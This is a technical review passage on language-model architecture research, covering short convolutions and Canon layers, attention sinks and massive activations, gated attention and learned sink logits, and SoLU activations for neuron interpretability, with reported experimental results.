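Whether Mamba needs the convolution is more contested. Destiny Okpekpe and Antonio Orvieto found that Mamba without a convolution can recover much of its recall if the learning rate is tuned. Boesch and Wee tested this objection in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), using one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and, again, 32 pairs. At a shared learning rate, adding a convolution raised accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98 in a gated version of DeltaNet and from 0.15 to 0.59 in Mamba-2, Mamba's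 successor.

After tuning, gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 without the convolution and 0.999 with it, so the convolution's advantage shrank to 0.13. Mamba-2 without the convolution never exceeded 0.17. The objection holds for the DeltaNet family, whose recurrence can learn most of the association by itself, but not for this version of Mamba-2. However, Boesch and Wee wrote their own implementation of Mamba-2, which trains less well than the official one.

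### When the pairs are not adjacent

In ordinary associative recall, the value always follows its key, so a short filter is enough to connect them. Arora and colleagues also built a harder task, Associative Treecall, from an artificial grammar that generates tree-shaped sentences. The model must recall a symbol's parent, and the distance between the two varies. A rough English equivalent is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is John regardless of how many words separate "John" from "chicken".

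Most architectures kept their earlier mechanism. Attention and Based stored the association at the value token, and the standard Mamba retrieved it directly. But Mamba could now learn the task without its convolution, assigning the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. Arora and colleagues recovered most of this Mamba's performance by restoring its vectors at the value position. The model had learned two-layer induction, using its recurrent layers for both the linking and the retrieval.

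A Mamba without convolutions can therefore represent two-layer induction, but it didn't learn to do so on the simpler-looking task. The variable distances in the tree task may have led the model to learn a more general way of linking tokens. However, the tree task also used a vocabulary of 20 symbols, compared with 8,192, and trained for twice as many passes through the data, and either difference could have made induction easier to learn.

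### Canon layers

The designs so far mix neighbouring tokens in one place, such as the keys or the input to a recurrent update. Allen-Zhu proposed adding the same kind of mixing throughout the network. A Canon layer, named after the musical form in which a melody returns after a delay, computes

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the weights $w_0$ to $w_3$, which are the same at every position in the text. The full design has four of these layers in each transformer layer: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the MLP, and inside the MLP before its activation function. In a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, they add less than 0.5% to the parameters.

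A one-layer transformer with Canon layers could copy 500 tokens with vectors of 16 entries, as an ordinary two-layer transformer could. One would expect this one-layer reduction from smeared keys. But Canon layers also helped on tasks where needing one fewer layer shouldn't matter much.

In one such task, the model reads the links of a cycle in random order and has to name the item $k$ steps after a given one, without writing down intermediate steps. An ordinary RoPE transformer trained on up to eight steps had almost zero accuracy at four steps, while one with Canon layers exceeded 50% at eight. Every model had the same training budget, so Allen-Zhu presents this as a difference in how quickly the models learn, not in what they could eventually learn.

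Two findings suggest that Canon layers do more than join neighbouring tokens near the input. Adding them to the first transformer layer alone gave only a small part of the improvement. In some settings, models with and without Canon layers learned one-step questions equally fast but differed greatly on questions that needed more steps.

Allen-Zhu's explanation is about how training corrects earlier computations. To answer a question with several steps, lower layers must store information at earlier tokens that wouldn't be needed for a question with fewer steps, so the training signal has to reach those tokens. Attention can carry it there only after a head has learned which tokens to attend to, whereas a Canon layer provides a route from the start. This would explain both findings, but it extends a theory developed for feed-forward networks to language models, and the accuracy comparisons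 support it only indirectly.

The effect was even larger on transformers without positional encoding (NoPE). They scored near zero on these synthetic tasks, but with Canon layers they matched RoPE transformers that also had them, and did slightly better on the multi-step task. They also beat NoPE models that used ALiBi. They remained weaker on long sequences with nested grammar, where the distance between far-apart tokens matters more.

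This is plausible because a short convolution directly supplies the nearby tokens that RoPE models pick out with fast rotations. Allen-Zhu found that models with Canon layers did better with RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions than on all or none of them.

### Gains in larger language models

At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Canon layers raised NoPE models to the level of RoPE models on ordinary text. For RoPE models, any gain was too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) then compared Llama-style transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on at least ten times as many tokens. The table shows the average over 13 benchmarks and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The last column gives the reduction in training tokens needed to match the standard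 model's final MMLU score.

| Parameters and training tokens | Benchmark average, standard → Canon | MMLU, standard → Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |

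Each model had two training runs with different learning rates but the same seed. In every setting, the worse run with Canon layers beat the better standard run on the benchmark average. In a separate test at 4 billion parameters, an optimized implementation of the layers made each training step 2.1 to 3.3% slower.

However, the models with Canon layers applied RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, while the standard models applied it to all of them, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the gain comes from the Canon layers. They probably contribute, because they helped on the synthetic tasks even with full RoPE.

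The problem is most serious for long inputs. In one test, the model reads the birth years of five people, scattered through unrelated text, and must give one of them. With about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the standard model with 1.3 billion parameters had 39.8% accuracy and the modified one had 93.1%. But the birth years and the question can push the input past the 4,096 tokens used in training, and RoPE models often fail beyond their training length. Much of the difference could therefore come from the reduced RoPE.

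The improvement in multi-step reasoning on synthetic tasks has not clearly carried over to language models. On questions that required combining two stated facts without intermediate steps, the 8-billion-parameter transformers answered about half correctly, while guessing would get a third right. The smaller ones scored close to chance, with or without Canon layers.

Access to neighbouring tokens also doesn't solve the second half of induction, which is finding the right association later. Allen-Zhu also trained three families of recurrent models, all with short convolutions. On the birth-year test with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, none of them exceeded 73.3%, even with added Canon layers, while both 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed above 97%. Five names and years should fit easily in the recurrent state, so Allen-Zhu suspects that the models haven't learned to preserve them reliably.

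### Which attention heads remain

If a convolution already supplies the previous token, a language model may not need previous-token heads. Neither of Allen-Zhu's studies reports which heads form in the trained models, and Part 4.1 explicitly leaves out interpretability analyses. Researchers could check by running the standard tests for these heads on all 16 transformers from the larger study, which Allen-Zhu has released in matched pairs with and without Canon layers.

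The closest available evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who counted the blending weights in their 2.9-billion-parameter model. The table sorts the model's 128 sets of keys and values by whether the current or the previous token has the larger weight.

| | Current value larger | Previous value larger |
|---|---|---|
| Current key larger | 50 | 9 |
| Previous key larger | 17 | 52 |

Only the 17 sets that combine the previous key with the current value have the form needed for one-layer induction. Xu and colleagues drew the initial weights from a random distribution that would put about 32 sets in each cell on average. Training therefore seems to have reduced the number of sets with this form, even though the design makes it easy to learn. Most heads take their key and value mainly from the same token. The count is only a rough guide to function because it ignores negative weights. In one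 set in the 17th layer, for example, the previous key dominates while the previous value is subtracted from the current one.

Attention maps can mislead for the 52 sets in the bottom-right cell. When such a head attends to position $j$, both the key it matches and the value it retrieves come mostly from position $j-1$. In the sequence A B C A B, the last B may appear to attend to C, as in an induction head, while the head actually matches the earlier B and copies B. A tool that uses only attention patterns would mislabel this head. The full behavioural test would catch the error because it also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

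Canon layers make attention maps even harder to interpret. They mix up to four tokens before attention and again in the keys and values, so the vector at one position no longer represents a single token plus whatever earlier heads have added. A search for previous-token heads could find none even though every layer has access to the previous token.

Ablation and interchange can mislead in the same way if researchers apply them only to attention heads. In a model with Canon layers, a convolution could perform the word assembly that Busigin and Pinter traced to an early attention output. Swapping that output would then have little effect, even though the mechanism still existed in the convolution, which the experiment did not test.

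Arora and colleagues avoided this mistake in their study of Mamba by intervening on the convolution itself. Their measurements between layers had initially suggested that Mamba didn't use induction, and they found the link between key and value only after this intervention. Even checking a list of components may miss the mechanism, since designers can build the same function into another part. According to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, the latest Mamba drops the separate short convolution, but its new recurrence implicitly applies a convolution to the input.

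These designs could also make some circuits easier to interpret. A previous-token head's attention depends on the input, so researchers have to test it on many texts. The weights of a Canon layer or a smeared key are fixed after training, so they show directly how much of the previous token is mixed in. Xu and colleagues suggest that their design may make induction heads much easier to locate, but they don't test this.

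The question already matters for models much larger than those in these experiments, because some of them use short convolutions inside attention. Allen-Zhu lists two recent open ones. Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, applies the convolutions to keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B applies them to keys.

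## Normalization, gating and attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when the head has nothing to retrieve. This happens to an induction head, for example, when the current token hasn't appeared before. In most language models, heads in this situation attend to the first token, whatever it is, which makes that token an attention sink.

A moderate gap in scores is enough to create one. Suppose that, among 100 tokens, the first has a score of 8 and the other 99 have a score of 0. The weight on the first token is then

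$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+99} \approx \frac{2981}{3080} \approx 97\%$$

If the first token's value vector is short, a head that attends mostly to that token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In a 124-million-parameter model that Wang (2026) trained for *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, value vectors at the first position averaged 0.42 times the length of those at later positions. The head can still respond to a matching token. If a later token scores 12, it takes 98% of the weight, leaving less than 2% for the sink.

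Sink tokens usually also carry massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few channels of the residual stream. These values make it harder to save memory by storing activations as 8-bit integers. If one scale must cover -3,800 to 3,800, its 256 levels are about 30 apart, and ordinary values near 1 all round to zero.

### From a spike to a sink

Sun and colleagues traced how the two phenomena are connected in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The spike starts in one or two early blocks, usually MLPs. In Llama 2 7B it starts in the MLP of the second layer. For the tokens that spike, the activation function leaves its input almost unchanged, so SwiGLU simply multiplies two projections of the vector, and the output in a spike channel $k$ is roughly

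$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $d$ is its number of entries, $s$ is a direction of length 1 stored in the weights, and $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s$. Because of the square, a token with a cosine of 0.9 gets 81 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.1. The spike channels share nearly the same direction $s$, so they all spike together and in fixed proportions.

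The first token aligns with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards $s$. In each of the seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also spike, because they attend mostly to themselves in early heads.

The spike persists in the residual stream through the middle of the network because the values that blocks there add to the spike channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. A block near the end then cancels the spike by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

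Normalization then removes most of what distinguishes one spike token from another. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 2,000, one is 1,000 and the rest are about 1. Its length is about 2,237. RMSNorm rescales it to length 64, so the two spikes become 57.2 and 28.6 and every other entry shrinks to about 0.03. A second token with the same two spikes but different content would give nearly the same vector. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens pointed in almost the same direction after the MLP added the spikes.

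Each attention head computes the spike token's key from this nearly constant vector, so the key barely varies from text to text. In some heads, most queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so these heads attend to the spike token by default. In other heads, queries are not aligned with the key in this way, and attention depends on content.

### Training models without parts of the chain

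These measurements describe how finished models work, but they can't show which parts a sink requires. Sun and colleagues therefore trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one element at a time. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, total 10 billion.

Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which one position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. Uniform attention would give the first token only about 7%. The normalization variants were:

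- **Sandwich norm**, which normalizes each block's output as well as its input: $h \leftarrow h+\mathrm{RMSNorm}(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)))$.
- **Query-key norm**, here a variant of sandwich norm that normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side.
- **DynamicTanh**, which replaces normalization with a tanh function that squashes each entry separately.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
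|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: pre-norm, SwiGLU, head dimension 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with query-key norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| Head dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head dimension 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 315 |
| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| GELU MLP | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
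| Single linear layer as MLP | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

All these models trained at a learning rate of 0.0003. When Sun and colleagues varied only the learning rate of the baseline, the sink ratio still changed nearly threefold:

| Learning rate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
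| 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| 0.0003 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |

A design with a sink ratio between 18.6% and 51.5% might therefore differ from the baseline only because the shared learning rate suits it better or worse. Training for twice as long also raised the baseline's sink ratio, to 63.3%, so designs could also differ because they learn at different speeds. Sun and colleagues report one result per setting, with no measure of variation between seeds.

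The effect of normalization on spikes is too large for the learning rate to explain. The largest activations in the three alternatives were between 92 and 520, while the baseline's was at least 1,447 at every learning rate. All three alternatives still had many sinks, so sinks can form without spikes. In the DynamicTanh model, heads still attended to the first token by default, but Sun and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

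Sandwich norm probably works by limiting the size of the values a block can add. Before the learned scale is applied, no entry of a normalized vector with 4,096 entries can exceed 64, so a single MLP can't easily add a value in the thousands.

The GELU result is harder to interpret. The GELU and SwiGLU models had the same perplexity and similar spikes, but the GELU model had many more sinks. Its sink ratio of 69.3% is higher than any produced by changing the learning rate, though not far above the 63.3% produced by longer training. The other two replacements show that sinks and moderately large activations can form without an ordinary MLP, with several layers gradually building up the large values.

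### Head dimension and context length

Sun and colleagues explain the effect of head dimension geometrically. A head has to separate the sink's key from all the others, which is easier with 128 dimensions than with 8. Because smaller heads also have fewer parameters, the researchers ran a second comparison that held the total size of all heads constant. The sink ratio was 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 and 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256.

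Small heads also made the models less accurate, so these models may have fewer sinks simply because they learned less. However, the baseline trained at a learning rate of 0.00015 had the same perplexity as the model with 512 small heads (10.7), yet its sink ratio was still 31.8%. Head dimension therefore seems to have its own effect on sinks.

The same comparison is evidence against using sinks to judge training, because models with equal perplexity can have very different sink ratios. Sun and colleagues call the sink ratio a robust proxy for "optimization health", since poor settings usually lowered it. However, keeping the learning rate high until the end of training also gave a perplexity of 10.7, with a sink ratio of 56.8%.

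In another experiment, only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted towards the training loss. Perplexity stayed at 10.1, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% and the largest activation rose to 38,470. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby tokens are enough to make a prediction. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and these models had not been trained to predict tokens at such early positions, which weakens the evidence. The same heads might still use a sink thousands of tokens into a text. The result does show that very large spikes can occur without many sinks, at least on short texts.

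### Gated attention

If a head uses the sink to reduce its output, a more direct control should make the sink unnecessary. Suppose the sink's value vector is zero and its attention weight is $a_1$. The head's output is then

$$\sum_{j} a_j v_j = (1-a_1)\sum_{j>1}\frac{a_j}{1-a_1}\,v_j$$

The sum on the right is the output the head would have if the sink were absent. The sink multiplies it by $1-a_1$, a factor that depends on the query. A learned gate can do the same without using any attention:

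$$Y' = Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

Here $Y$ is the output of the attention heads, $X$ is the normalized residual stream at the current token, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried this gate at five places in the attention block. Their main comparison used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. These models have many alternative MLPs and use only a few for each token, so only about 2.5 billion parameters are active for each token. Gates on the queries, the keys or the final output of the block hardly improved perplexity. Gates on the values helped, and gates on each head's output helped most. The table gives the share of all attention that goes to the first token, which is a different measure from the sink ratio.

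| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Head output, separate gate for each entry | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Head output, one gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Head output, same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Head output, gates independent of the input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Head output, gates limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |
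| Values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |

To remove most of the sink, the gate must depend on the current token, differ between heads and be able to close almost completely. One would expect this if the gate replaces the sink, since a sink also depends on the query and acts separately in each head. A gate on the values doesn't meet the first condition, because it depends on the token being attended to rather than the current token.

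Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models. A separate gate for each channel cut the sink ratio to 4.5%, and one for each head cut it to 6.4%, both far below the range that changing the learning rate produced. One gate shared by all heads left the ratio at 31.2%, and gates that did not depend on the input left it above 41%. Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in all these runs.

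In Qiu and colleagues' models, gating also improved accuracy. The per-entry gate raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8. It added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra query heads helped less, reducing perplexity only to 5.953. The per-head gate achieved most of the per-entry gate's gain with 1.6 million parameters. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with a narrower MLP to keep the size equal, gating raised the MMLU score less, from 59.1 to 59.6.

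Gates limited to values between 0.5 and 1 left the sink almost intact but still gave about half of the improvement in perplexity, so much of this gain doesn't come from removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to nonlinearity. Without a gate, a head multiplies by its value matrix and then by its output matrix, with only a weighted average in between, so the two act as a single low-rank matrix. A nonlinear gate between them lets the head compute functions that a single linear map can't.

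Gating also made training more stable. In 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate to 0.008 raised the ungated model's perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated model's rose only from 7.29 to 7.33. Sandwich norm also restored stable training at the higher rate, with a perplexity of 7.41. Gating and sandwich norm both keep massive activations down, which suggests that these activations contribute to the instability.

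Gating also made it easier to extend the models to longer texts. Qiu and colleagues trained both 1.7-billion-parameter models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then stretched the RoPE frequencies to reach 128,000 tokens without further training. On texts of 32,000 tokens, the stretching cut the ungated model's score on a long-text benchmark from 79.5 to 37.9, but the gated model's only from 79.8 to 72.9. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks work badly when the rotation changes, but they have no rigorous explanation.

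Alibaba's Qwen team led this work and has since used the gate in Qwen3-Next (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*).

### Learned sink logits

Another solution changes the softmax itself. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to its denominator, so that the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss replaces the 1 with a learned quantity for each head $h$:

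$$a_{ts}=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{score}_{ts})}{\exp(b_h)+\sum_{r\le t}\exp(\mathrm{score}_{tr})}$$

This is equivalent to adding a phantom token with score $b_h$ and value zero. If $b_h=8$ and 100 real tokens all score 0, the phantom gets about 97% of the weight, as the first token did in the earlier example. Miller's version fixes $b_h$ at 0, so the phantom would get only about 1%, and the head would have to lower the scores of all the real tokens to keep its output near zero.

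Wang trained matched models with and without this logit, using three seeds for each. At 124 million parameters, adding the logit cut attention to the first token from 6.0% to 0.5% and returned that token's value vector to ordinary length. The logit received 31% of all attention, so heads put more weight on no token when the design made that easy. The need for this seems to grow with model size, since the logit's share rose from 12% at 10 million parameters to 54% at 350 million. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang measured a share of 34 to 48%.

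Loss improved by only 0.019 nats at 10 million parameters and 0.005 at 124 million. At 350 million the average improvement was 0.010, but one of the three seeds accounted for most of it. Wang's explanation is that larger models already get most of the benefit from an ordinary sink.

Wang also tested gates that depend only on the value vector. One of them left 7.1% of attention on the first token, slightly more than the baseline. The first token's value vector was no longer short, because the gate suppressed it instead. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that gating the values leaves a substantial sink, and it gives a more specific reason. The gate keeps the first token's contribution to the output small, so the head can still use that token as a sink.

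A learned sink logit also makes attention weights easier to interpret. In an ordinary model, a weight of 90% on the first token could mean the head is reading that token or is idle, and only the value vector shows which. Weight on the sink logit always means the head is reducing its output.

### Why the spikes grow so large

The chain that Sun and colleagues describe doesn't explain the size of the spikes. In the example with spikes of 2,000 and 1,000, doubling both would change their normalized values by less than 0.1%. Later blocks would receive almost the same inputs, so the forward computation creates little pressure during training to make the spikes larger.

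Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients. Training sends a gradient back from each head output $y_t$ to the values it used. The gradient for the value at position $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_s}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y_t}$$

If 2,000 later tokens each place half their attention weight on the first token, its value vector receives the equivalent of 1,000 full gradients. In six models, including Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

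Normalization passes on only a vector's direction, and a small change turns a long vector less than a short one. The gradient passing back through normalization therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the vector's length. Chen and colleagues propose that massive activations grow because they protect earlier layers from the concentrated gradient.

To test this, they weakened the gradient in another way, scaling each value vector by

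$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

where each head learns its own $C$. This mainly affects short vectors, such as those at a sink. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical excess gradient at the first token fell from 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The sinks remained and the massive activations shrank considerably.

The scaling also changes the forward computation, so Chen and colleagues trained another model that used the original values in the forward pass and scaled only the gradients. Its massive activations also shrank, but it kept many of its sinks. Only the gradients differed at the start of training, so this is good evidence that gradients help determine the size of massive activations. But the largest model trained from scratch had 1 billion parameters, and this control had only 300 million.

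These results confirm that sinks don't need spikes, but they challenge one of Sun and colleagues' inferences. Spikes are very small under query-key norm, which Sun and colleagues take as confirmation that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys. The gradient account is also consistent with small spikes. In that design there is no normalization before the values, so a long vector no longer weakens the gradient that comes back through the values, and a spike would lose its benefit.

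It could also explain why Qiu and colleagues' gate on the values reduced massive activations from 1,053 to 125 but left much of the attention sink, since a nearly closed gate blocks gradients too. In Kim and colleagues' models, which have the architecture of Pythia-410M, gating the head output reduced attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%, the excess gradient on its value from 25 to 6 times the average, and the largest activation from 320 to 67. Because all three fell together, this comparison can't show which caused which.

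### Weight decay and the choice of channels

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked spikes through training, mostly in a 51-million-parameter model and in saved Pythia checkpoints. They found that weight decay limits the size of the spikes. The peak was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. Sun and colleagues also found that removing weight decay raised the largest activation in their baseline from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%.

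McClendon and colleagues also tested the gradient account by removing large channels one at a time. The gradient at the sink changed in inverse proportion to the overall length of the token's vector, as Chen and colleagues predict. No single channel had a special role, and removing the largest one changed the vector's length by only about 5%.

Which channels spike depends on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M had no channel in common among their top three. In the run that McClendon and colleagues tracked, the channels settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Researchers therefore can't reuse one model's list of spike channels for another model, even if the architecture and data are the same.

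The channels also compensate for one another, so ablating them individually would make each look nearly irrelevant. At an intermediate checkpoint of Pythia-410M, removing any one of the three main channels lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has strong sinks too, but it uses parts that Llama models lack. It has learned absolute positions, and its queries include a learned bias $b$, a constant vector that is the same for every token. The bias adds a term to the attention score:

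$$q_t\cdot k_s=(W_q x_t)\cdot k_s + b\cdot k_s$$

Here $x_t$ is the normalized stream at position $t$. The last term doesn't depend on $x_t$, so a key that matches the bias attracts attention from every later token.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the first position supplies such a key in the 124-million-parameter model. The first layer's MLP turns that position's vector into a signal with extreme values in three channels. The key matrices of later layers read those channels and produce a key that matches the bias. To test each part of this mechanism, Ran-Milo and colleagues intervened on 300 texts and measured the attention to the first position from tokens in the second half of each text.

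| Intervention | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 1.7% |
| Swap the MLP's signals for positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw position vectors in the MLP's output | 55.7% |
| Remove the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three spike channels | 36.7% |
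| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 56.3% |

The controls support this explanation. Removing the word has almost no effect, while changing its position vector nearly eliminates the sink. Swapping the MLP's version of the positional signal also nearly eliminates it, but swapping the raw vectors at the same point does not. Some attention remains after several interventions, so other components must contribute.

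Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that no part of this circuit is necessary for sinks in general, because other models form them without query biases, without MLPs or without positional encodings. They conclude that different architectures form sinks through different circuits. Sun and colleagues' attention-only model, for example, has no MLPs and has a sink ratio of 73.9%.

How different the circuits are depends on the level of description, as with the Clock and the Pizza. In both GPT-2 and Llama, an early MLP writes extreme values into a few channels, and later heads turn them into a key that matches most queries. The models differ in how they identify the first token: GPT-2 uses its position vector, while Llama uses the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. They also differ in how queries are made to match the key, although Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that the query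 matrix could produce a constant component that replaces a missing bias. They traced the circuit only in GPT-2.

How to remove a sink depends on the model's architecture. Setting the query biases to zero cuts the sink in GPT-2 by more than half, but Llama models have no query biases to change. Leaving these biases out of a new model probably wouldn't prevent sinks, since training can produce sinks through other components. An output gate is more promising because it gives heads another way to reduce their output.

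## Activation functions and the readability of neurons

MLPs help create attention sinks, but researchers think their main role is to store much of what a language model knows. They are hard to interpret by examining individual neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as one would expect if the model stores its features in superposition. The choice of activation function can affect how many neurons respond to only one thing.

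Without an activation function, nothing would distinguish individual neurons from other directions in the MLP's hidden layer. The MLP would compute $W_2W_1h$, and for any rotation $R$ we could replace $W_1$ with $RW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2R^{-1}$. This would change the neurons' values but not the output. ReLU and GELU act on each neuron separately, so the same replacement generally changes the output. This makes training somewhat more likely to align features with single neurons, but not if representing more features than there are neurons lowers the loss more.

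### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the first deliberate attempt to strengthen this alignment in language models through the activation function. GELU is close to $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, which treats each neuron independently. They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the layer's neurons and called the result SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)}$$

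| Input to four neurons | Output of SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1, 1) | (3.5, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

A feature that drives one neuron strongly passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks. Training should therefore tend to give each important feature its own neuron.

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues found that adding a layer normalization straight after SoLU removed this drop. With it, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. They did better on arithmetic and worse on trivia questions, with no overall trend, and training slowed by less than 1%.

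To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to read, team members rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from each matched ordinary model, at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

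In models with 1 to 40 layers, using SoLU with an extra normalization step raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five of the neurons tested, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognize, but they don't know. They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the standard and SoLU models, so some of the gain seems to come from the normalization.

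The SoLU models let the team study layers they had previously been unable to make sense of, especially the first MLP. Many neurons there responded to words that the tokenizer had split. This is consistent with later work by Busigin and Pinter, who traced the assembly of words to early layers. Three other early neurons responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them responded to it in English.

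### How normalization lets superposition back in

Layer normalization ignores the overall scale of its input, so the denominator of the softmax cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\odot\exp(x))$$

Dividing by the sum therefore changes the activations that researchers look at, but not what the model computes. Suppose a feature spread over two of four neurons produces the input (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks it to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which an observer could easily dismiss as noise. Normalization, before its learned scaling, then turns it into (1, 1, -1, -1). A much stronger input, (4, 4, 0, 0), gives the same normalized output. A model can thus send features through small activations and recover them at full size.

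Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the normalization than before it. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one neuron and the sorting was informal and not blinded.

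Elhage and colleagues say that SoLU makes some features easier to read but may hide others more deeply. The ratings used only the strongest activations, so they can't detect hidden features. For this reason, the team was more pessimistic about the rating method in a later note, especially for judging designs that push strong activations to have one meaning.

The recovery in performance is also circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis. If models need more features than they have neurons, a function that suppresses shared neurons should reduce performance, and a way around that suppression should restore it. But the team had first added the normalization to improve training, and it may have helped for that reason too.

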